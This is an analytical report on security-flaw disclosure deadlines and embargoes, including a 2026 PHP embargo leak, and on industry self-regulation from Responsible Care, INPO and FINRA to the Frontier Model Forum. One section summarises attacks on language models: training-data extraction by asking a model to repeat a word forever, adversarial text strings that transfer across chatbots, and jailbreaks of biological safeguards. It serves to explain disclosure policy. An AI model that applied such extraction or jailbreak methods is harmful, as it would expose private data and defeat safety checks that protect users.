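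A patch also has to reach people. A chip company may fix its driver promptly, while the phone makers that use it take months to pass the fix on. To put pressure on the whole chain, Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which Project Zero announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, that a report exists. Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page lists the vendor, product and deadline but gives no technical details. One entry lists a flaw in Apple's image software, reported on 30 October 2026 and due for publication on 28 January 2027. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic.

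### Leaks, buyers and lawyers

A deadline works best between one finder and one vendor. When many companies use the same faulty part, they all need time to prepare patches while everyone keeps the flaw secret, which is called an embargo. The first large embargo followed Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls helping Kaminsky gather the companies involved. They released their patches together, but 13 days later a security firm accidentally published the details of the flaw.

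The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors, broke before the patches were ready. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than four months past the usual 90-day deadline. Programmers had to change the Linux operating system, whose code is public, and outsiders began to guess what the changes were for. The Register, a technology news site, reported the problem on 2 January, and the companies published the next day. Smaller cloud companies outside the embargo had received no warning.

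Stigler's formula for repeated offences shows why embargoes involving many companies are fragile. If 100 companies know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. Excluding companies lowers that chance but leaves their customers exposed on the day of publication.

Some finders sell flaws instead of disclosing them to the vendor, because a buyer pays more. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Governments buy flaws and also find their own. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before somebody stole and published the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 criminals built the tool into WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Chinese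 law limits finders' ability to threaten publication. Since September 2021, researchers there generally may not publish a flaw before a patch exists, and vendors must report flaws to the government within two days.

In the past, vendors also tried to block disclosure through the courts. In 2005 Cisco obtained an injunction against Michael Lynn after he gave a talk about attacking its routers, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference proceedings. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its ticket system. The judge lifted the order only after the conference. Vendors have less reason to fear a disclosure deadline if they can sue the researcher.

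### From custom to law

Legal threats against security researchers are less common now. Many companies have published safe harbours, which are promises not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and warning users, but it sets no fixed deadline and carries no penalty of its own.

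The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act backs its reporting deadlines with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act's wider duties, which include fixing flaws without delay and having a disclosure policy, start in December 2027.

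These duties only partly replace the finder's deadline. The reporting rule covers flaws that attackers already use, and it requires vendors to tell the government quickly, not to patch by a set date. More than fifty security experts warned in 2023 that the rule would give dozens of agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies and criminals would want to steal. Flaws that only a researcher knows about are far more common, and the deadline for patching them still comes from the threat of publication.

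### The PHP leak

In October 2026, an embargo among roughly a hundred companies on disclosing flaws in PHP failed two days before its planned end. PHP is a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when one of the foundation's developers noticed that PHP could corrupt its memory if a request used up the available space at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every possible fix risked breaking other software. The security team, which decided by consensus, started and stopped work for months, and no outside finder was ready to publish the problem.

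On 11 August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif reported a way to use the fault to run their own commands on a server. They had been auditing PHP with AI through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. OpenAI and the security company Wiz also reported the fault independently that month. The PHP Foundation made fixing it the top priority from the day of Calif's report. The same team had been unable to choose a fix in many months, but produced one in 71 days once outsiders knew about the flaw. Outside knowledge may not fully explain the change, because the August report also proved that the danger was real.

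Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, gives both sides of the dispute that arose after the secret began to spread. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard's staff asked a frontier AI model to look for serious flaws in PHP and found the one the researchers had found. The next day they joined the embargo and received the full details.

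On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared online, and PHP's maintainers brought the release forward a day, to 21 October. Half an hour later Calif mistakenly posted a video of a working attack. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that banks in Japan went offline. Chainguard then published its fixed version more than six hours before the agreed time, while other distributors were still preparing theirs.

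Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that other members had confirmed attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing. Barnes sides with Adermann, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ended whenever this happened would have no effect. Later evidence supports Lorenc somewhat. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October, though nobody knows whether it would have worked on a real system. An exception for "exploitation" weakens any embargo if each member can decide alone what the word covers.

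Chainguard drew some public criticism for the breach, and Lorenc apologised to the maintainers for the stress. PHP's maintainers could leave the company out next time, but it would lose little, because it found the flaw by itself in one night with only a hint.

The feared mass break-ins did not happen. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by late on 21 October, according to Riley, but a firm that protects more than five million WordPress sites had seen no confirmed compromises by the next day. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records two successful attacks on its decoy servers on 28 October. That day Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. Early attributions need some caution, because another security company had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were behind an attack on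 a European government agency (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes the small number of known victims to both the embargo, which let the largest web hosts patch early, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck probably mattered more, because anyone could study the patches once they were public, and a great many servers remained unpatched. If exploitation had been easy, the millions of attempts would have produced more than a handful of known victims.

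### Thirty days instead of ninety

Three weeks after the PHP release, Project Zero dropped its 30-day adoption period. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details once the patch is out protects nobody and gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

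Google Project Zero will publish bugs after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. The window will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies in 2027, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes it to the growing chance that someone else finds the same flaw.

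As a hypothetical example, if others have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a flaw on any given day, they have about a 9 per cent chance of finding it within 90 days, and a 30-day deadline cuts this to 3 per cent. That is a small reduction in risk, and a careful patch may be worth the wait. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, the figures are about 60 and 26 per cent, and the extra two months of secrecy are much harder to defend. Finding flaws has become cheap. *wp2shell* (2026) reports using an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in WordPress in ten hours for about $25, and notes that brokers would pay vastly more for it.

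Some vendors cannot meet a shorter deadline. A 30-day limit on the PHP flaw would have expired on 10 September, with no patch ready and most of the web exposed. The patch came in October, after 71 days, even though developers eventually worked on it around the clock. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the seven critical flaws fixed in November included an incomplete repair of the flaws patched in October.

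PHP's security team had worked through more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A penalty can make Apple assign more engineers, but a small non-profit may have no money to hire them. For such projects, funding and help with patches would shorten the time users are at risk more reliably than an earlier disclosure deadline.

The PHP case also counts against Project Zero's 2025 trial. Chainguard found the flaw after hearing roughly what the public tracker discloses about every flaw, which is the name of the affected product. As Moussouris puts it, "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." When the trial began, a product's name was much less useful to an attacker.

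### Flaws in AI models

Researchers have already applied the 90-day custom to an AI model. In 2023 a team that included members of Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT would start to output text from its training data, including people's contact details, when asked to repeat a single word for ever. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI blocked the trick, but the researchers pointed out that the model still contained the memorised text and that another prompt might extract it.

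A programmer can usually find and replace the faulty lines in PHP, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and its developer can often block a known attack without removing the weakness behind it. Meeting a disclosure deadline therefore means little unless someone tests variations on the attack. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least protect all users at once, without the delay that phone owners face. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies.

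One flaw may also affect many developers. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues generated strings of odd-looking text that made freely available models answer harmful requests, and found that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer it may concern. Some developers already exchange threat information privately, but outsiders who find a flaw have no equivalent of CERT/CC to coordinate its disclosure. A central system would make embargoes harder to keep, since each additional recipient could leak the report.

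Researchers also depend more on the developer than Project Zero does on Microsoft. Anyone can buy a copy of Windows and analyse it on their own computer, but the developer of a hosted model can close a researcher's account. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. But in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes such protections, found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI in any of the ten state bills on frontier AI it examined.

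Disclosure deadlines are hardest to enforce when publishing would do more harm than the developer's delay. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus more infectious. Publishing it would embarrass the developer but do far more to endanger everyone else. A responsible researcher won't publish, and the developer knows this, so the deadline puts no pressure on it. When OpenAI offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for prompts that defeated its biological safeguards, it required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. That is a sensible precaution with such material, but it also means that participants can't threaten to publish if OpenAI is slow to act.

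A finder could instead announce that a developer has left a serious flaw open for 90 days, but keep the prompt secret. This resembles Project Zero's early announcements, and the objection from the PHP case is weaker here because attackers already assume that most models have some such flaw. Customers and regulators would learn which developers were slow. For them to believe the claim, someone other than the finder and the developer would have to run the secret prompt and confirm that it still works.

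## What happens when industries police themselves?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers each set up a body to discipline their own industry, and the body's members pay for it. The National Institutes of Health, the browser makers and Project Zero, by contrast, did not belong to the groups they disciplined.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical makers launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group, followed at the end of the decade. The American industry needed to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from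 another.

Every member had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. A firm could in theory meet its duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its enforcement of the codes a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

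King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which larger American factories must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

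Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the inverse of the smallest spill that the law treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They added up 246 chemicals in this way. Then they estimated what a plant of the same size, in the same line of business and the same year, would normally emit, and calculated

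relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

They standardised the result so that one point is about one standard deviation among comparable plants. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

Members were dirtier than similar firms that had not joined, and they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year. A second test compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members became cleaner, but the programme does not seem to be the reason. King and Lenox suggest that it may even have helped non-members more, by drawing public attention to them.

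The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, to control for lasting differences between firms that their data had missed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test relied on little data, because only firms that joined or left after 1990 could show a change. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. None of the tests showed that joining made a firm improve faster.

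Dirty firms had good reasons to join the programme. Membership made them look like their cleaner competitors and let them claim, after an accident, that they had followed accepted practice. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. But a shared reputation doesn't necessarily make firms behave well, because an association can protect it without reducing pollution.

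Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Their main method assumes that pressure from pollution regulators led some firms to join but did not affect accidents in any other way. If that pressure also made managers more careful, the estimate is too high. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent on the same base.

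Even the smaller figure is better than anything King and Lenox found for pollution. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Firms therefore had a reason to use good advice about preventing explosions even if nobody checked, but much less reason to spend money on cleaner air.

### Outside certification

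When the research attracted attention again in 2002, Terry Yosie of the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, replied that the programme had changed. He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, the council required all members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

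The reform introduced the inspections critics had wanted, but it had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change and detected no average effect on emissions. Their sample covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

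Both studies could have missed a small benefit. The programme also had less to add by 2002, because the law already required about three-quarters of the original practices. But the auditors certified only that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, so a firm with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Medical journals had a similar problem with trial registration.

### Why nuclear companies watch each other

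In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards stricter than the government's and inspect every plant against them. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

Nuclear utilities shared financial risks as well as a reputation. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan set back plans for new reactors in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors. American law also makes operators pay for each other's accidents. A plant's own insurance covers the first $500 million of damage to the public. Beyond that, the owner of every other large reactor in the country can owe up to about $158 million per reactor. The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited,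 which covers damage to the plants themselves. Political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*.

A careless operator still keeps all the money it saves and bears only part of the cost of an accident. But the other operators know they would pay much of the rest, so they have good reason to inspect its plants and punish it. In the diamond trade, by contrast, a dealer would refuse to deal with a defaulter only if he feared for his own reputation.

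### Inspections, grades and insurance

After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It described teams of about 20 people who inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and one or two more on the report. They also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

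INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the companies with top grades, in front of the other guests.

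Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that executives had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Michael Morris, who ran a utility with dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors but was less sure about his coal plants. Lower-level safety managers often struggle to get money from headquarters, but here the person who controlled the money faced the embarrassment.

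Poor grades also carried a financial penalty, because the insurer, NEIL, could see the grades and charged lower premiums to sites with good ones. NEIL required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight, which none had ever tried to do. A company that left INPO would therefore probably have lost its insurance.

In its own account, included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO says it now monitors plants continuously and spends more time on the weak ones, though each site still has a major visit about every two years. If a company does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend its membership.

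The public never sees INPO's grades, so people who live near a plant have to trust INPO's judgment. Members are also supposed to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that workers would not speak frankly to inspectors otherwise. Certificate authorities, by contrast, must report their mistakes in public. Secrecy weakens INPO's system less than one might expect, because the people most able to punish a bad operator, its peers and its insurer, do see the grades.

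INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox, quoting Rees, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. King and Lenox also mention two cases in which INPO gave the agency its own assessment of a plant, one of which ended in a shutdown order.

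The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed that INPO needed this support. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees who slept at work. For more than two years, private pressure failed to make the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, fix them, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. INPO helped bring about the removal of the company's leaders only after the shutdown, in 1988, which greatly increased its standing in the industry.

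### Has INPO made reactors safer?

American reactors have become much more reliable since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the country has had no similar accident. Unplanned shutdowns are less frequent, workers receive less radiation, and the typical plant now produces more than 93 per cent of the electricity it could. But INPO reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

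It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

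Changes in ownership may have helped too. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies with unregulated prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after these sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects problems in the data and methods of such research and finds a much smaller effect, which is no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. The ownership changes therefore probably explain little of the improvement, but it is much harder to separate the NRC's contribution from INPO's.

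Safety is also more profitable at a reactor than at many chemical plants. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility may well earn more by following INPO's advice, so its compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave if following it reduced profits.

INPO's usual pressures hardly affect start-ups that have not yet built anything, because they have no plant to insure and no grade to be ashamed of. Yet an accident at a reactor they later build could hurt the rest of the industry. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to a system built around large reactors. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced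 reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is cutting its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut partly by the industry's better performance, and the agency's chair, Ho Nieh, has called INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. That may be true, but INPO built its record with a strong regulator behind it, and nobody knows how well it would do with a weaker one.

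### How FINRA became compulsory

Some people want an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers. Its members' fees provide most of its funding.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, grew out of a 1938 law that let brokers form associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Joining was voluntary, but the law let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so non-members had to trade on the same terms as the general public. From the 1960s, firms that stayed out came under direct SEC supervision instead, an option Congress abolished in 1983. A firm that buys and sells securities for the public must now, with narrow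 exceptions, belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. Expulsion from FINRA therefore generally ends a firm's brokerage business.

Congress put FINRA's power under the SEC's supervision. FINRA must submit each new rule to the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with federal law. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm accused of breaking a rule can ask for a hearing before a FINRA panel, then appeal to a second FINRA body, the SEC, and finally a federal court.

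A recent case strengthened that protection. FINRA tried to use a fast procedure to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, before the SEC could review the expulsion. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not do this, because the law makes membership compulsory and a private body may not put a firm out of business before the government has had a chance to review the decision. Legal backing makes expulsion by FINRA a much heavier penalty, but it also means that FINRA takes longer to impose it.

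### FINRA's record and its critics

FINRA examines each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky it seems, and its computers search trading records for signs of manipulation. It cannot subpoena anyone, but it can demand documents and testimony from its members and their staff, and it bars brokers who refuse.

This has not always been enough. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, and examiners visited it regularly for years while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that the examiners had missed chances to investigate further. FINRA pointed out that he ran the fraud through an investment advice business, over which it had no authority. FINRA still does not supervise separate investment advisers or insurance agents, and a broker it has barred can sometimes keep working in one of those trades.

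In 2023 FINRA imposed about $88 million in fines, barred roughly 180 people and expelled fewer than ten firms. In 2018 it had barred nearly 390 people and expelled 16 firms. Fines fluctuate even more, falling from over $170 million in 2016 to about $40 million in 2019.

Critics call these fines too low to deter large firms. FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021 for misleading customers and for failures that included long outages. The fine was about 6 per cent of the company's 2020 revenue. By the reasoning in the first section, such a fine deters a firm only if the breach brings in less than the fine, or if the firm also fears something worse, such as lawsuits or the loss of customers. FINRA replies that total fines depend on a few big cases and that it does not use fines to balance its budget. It also orders firms to repay customers, and it ordered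 Robinhood to repay about $12.6 million.

Another complaint is that FINRA treats large firms more gently. The firms it expels are nearly always small, while large ones usually settle, pay and stay in business. Expelling a firm with millions of customers would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong, which gives FINRA a reason for leniency besides favouritism. Browser makers faced the same difficulty with Symantec and solved it by phasing out its certificates, but moving millions of brokerage accounts would be harder. In 2022 FINRA revised its penalty guidelines, setting separate ranges for small and larger firms and removing the upper limit on larger firms' fines for some serious offences. These changes address the complaint as it applies to fines, but large firms still have little reason to fear expulsion.

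The most worrying evidence concerns brokers who reoffend. Egan, Matvos and Seru examined the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found new jobs in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed many offenders.

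Since January 2022, FINRA has been able to act against such firms. If a firm's staff have far more complaints and penalties on record than those of similar firms, FINRA can label it a "restricted firm" and make it deposit money that it cannot withdraw without permission. The deposit can help pay customers who later win claims. Critics say FINRA has been slow to use this power. The procedure is slow by design, because a firm can argue its case, have a hearing, and get one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff. FINRA defended these steps as a safeguard against restricting a firm by mistake. The number of restricted firms could also be low because other firms dismissed their worst brokers to escape the label, which would be a partial success. But those brokers may move to another firm, as the ones in Egan and colleagues' data often did.

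### What separates the three

| Regime | Coverage | Detection | Penalty | Public regulator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Association members, about a third of plants | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used | None in enforcing the codes |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Association members | Outside auditors check management systems | Loss of certification or membership | None in enforcing the codes |
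| INPO | Every commercial nuclear operator | Peer inspections and constant monitoring | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | The NRC can close a plant |
| FINRA | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Examinations and market surveillance | Fines, bars, loss of the right to trade | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |

In its early years, Responsible Care had no inspectors and no penalty that anyone expected it to use. The other two had both, and a public regulator could act when they failed. Chemical plants also had a regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, but it enforced its own rules and had no reason to act when a firm broke the association's codes. Adding auditors in 2005 raised the chance of detecting a missing procedure but did not make pollution more expensive for members.

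INPO's inspection methods are easier to copy than the conditions that helped it succeed. King and Lenox note that it had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. For most of INPO's early history, a utility could usually recover extra safety spending from its customers, who had no other supplier, and it lost nothing by sharing what it had learned with other utilities. Brokers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. Their association at first relied on refusing discounts to outsiders to attract members, and Congress eventually had to make membership compulsory.

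## Have AI developers kept their shared commitments?

AI developers have a trade body too, though it resembles early Responsible Care more than INPO or FINRA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It works on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum's *Publications*.

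To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report* names six board members, one from each member company. The Forum's 2025 revenue was $3 million, a tiny sum in this industry. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, financed by the founding companies and philanthropists, which supported a test of how well AI models can help with virology experiments.

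Between April and August 2025, the Forum published four technical reports on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, where to set limits, which safeguards to use and how to involve outside assessors. A fifth, on cyberattacks, followed in February 2026. Member companies decide for themselves whether to follow this advice.

### Sharing weaknesses with rivals

The Forum's members went further in March 2025 by signing an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Sharing is voluntary, and members may use what they receive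 only for safety and security.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. The update gave no figures and described no individual case, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, still listed only the original six participants.

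Members have good reason to share jailbreaks. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so each company probably learns more from its rivals' reports than it gives away. DNA suppliers were in a similar position when they quickly adopted a patch for their screening software. Capabilities of concern are harder to share, because a company that reports a dangerous new skill also shows its competitors how advanced its research is. If a member kept such a discovery to itself, the others would probably not find out.

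Neither the announcement of the agreement nor the annual report mentions a penalty for a member that shares nothing or ignores the Forum's advice. The Forum's by-laws may allow it to expel a member, but the decision would presumably fall to a board made up of the members' own executives. An expelled developer would lose its rivals' threat reports and some goodwill, but it would keep its models, customers and computing power. Several capable developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not members.

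### Promises to governments

Governments brokered the two best-known sets of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to break their models before release, to protect the models' weights (their trained parameters) from theft, and to publish reports on each significant new model's abilities and limits. No agency was responsible for checking whether they kept these promises.

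In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits that the company itself would set. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but nobody could punish a company that missed the deadline or exceeded its limits.

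In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) graded all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit only for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

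A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and said nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. But a company can tell the public that an outside auditor has tested its defences without revealing what they are. The low scores are therefore better evidence of whether anyone can verify the promises than of whether companies kept them.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and includes companies that never signed any commitments. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other developers, three of them Chinese, a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and chose the criteria, so the letter grades deserve some caution. The ranking is more informative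 because it broadly matches the White House study, which also put a few well-known developers far ahead of the rest.

Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed only the safety frameworks, scoring twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify what level of capability would make them pause development. Some of the criteria may suit a chemical plant better than a young technology, but a company that copied the best practice already in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Much of the shortfall was therefore not due to the technology's novelty.

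Most of the leading developers published a framework, as they had promised in Seoul, but publishing the results for each model on time was harder. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a card about three weeks after the release, and critics said it had too little detail.

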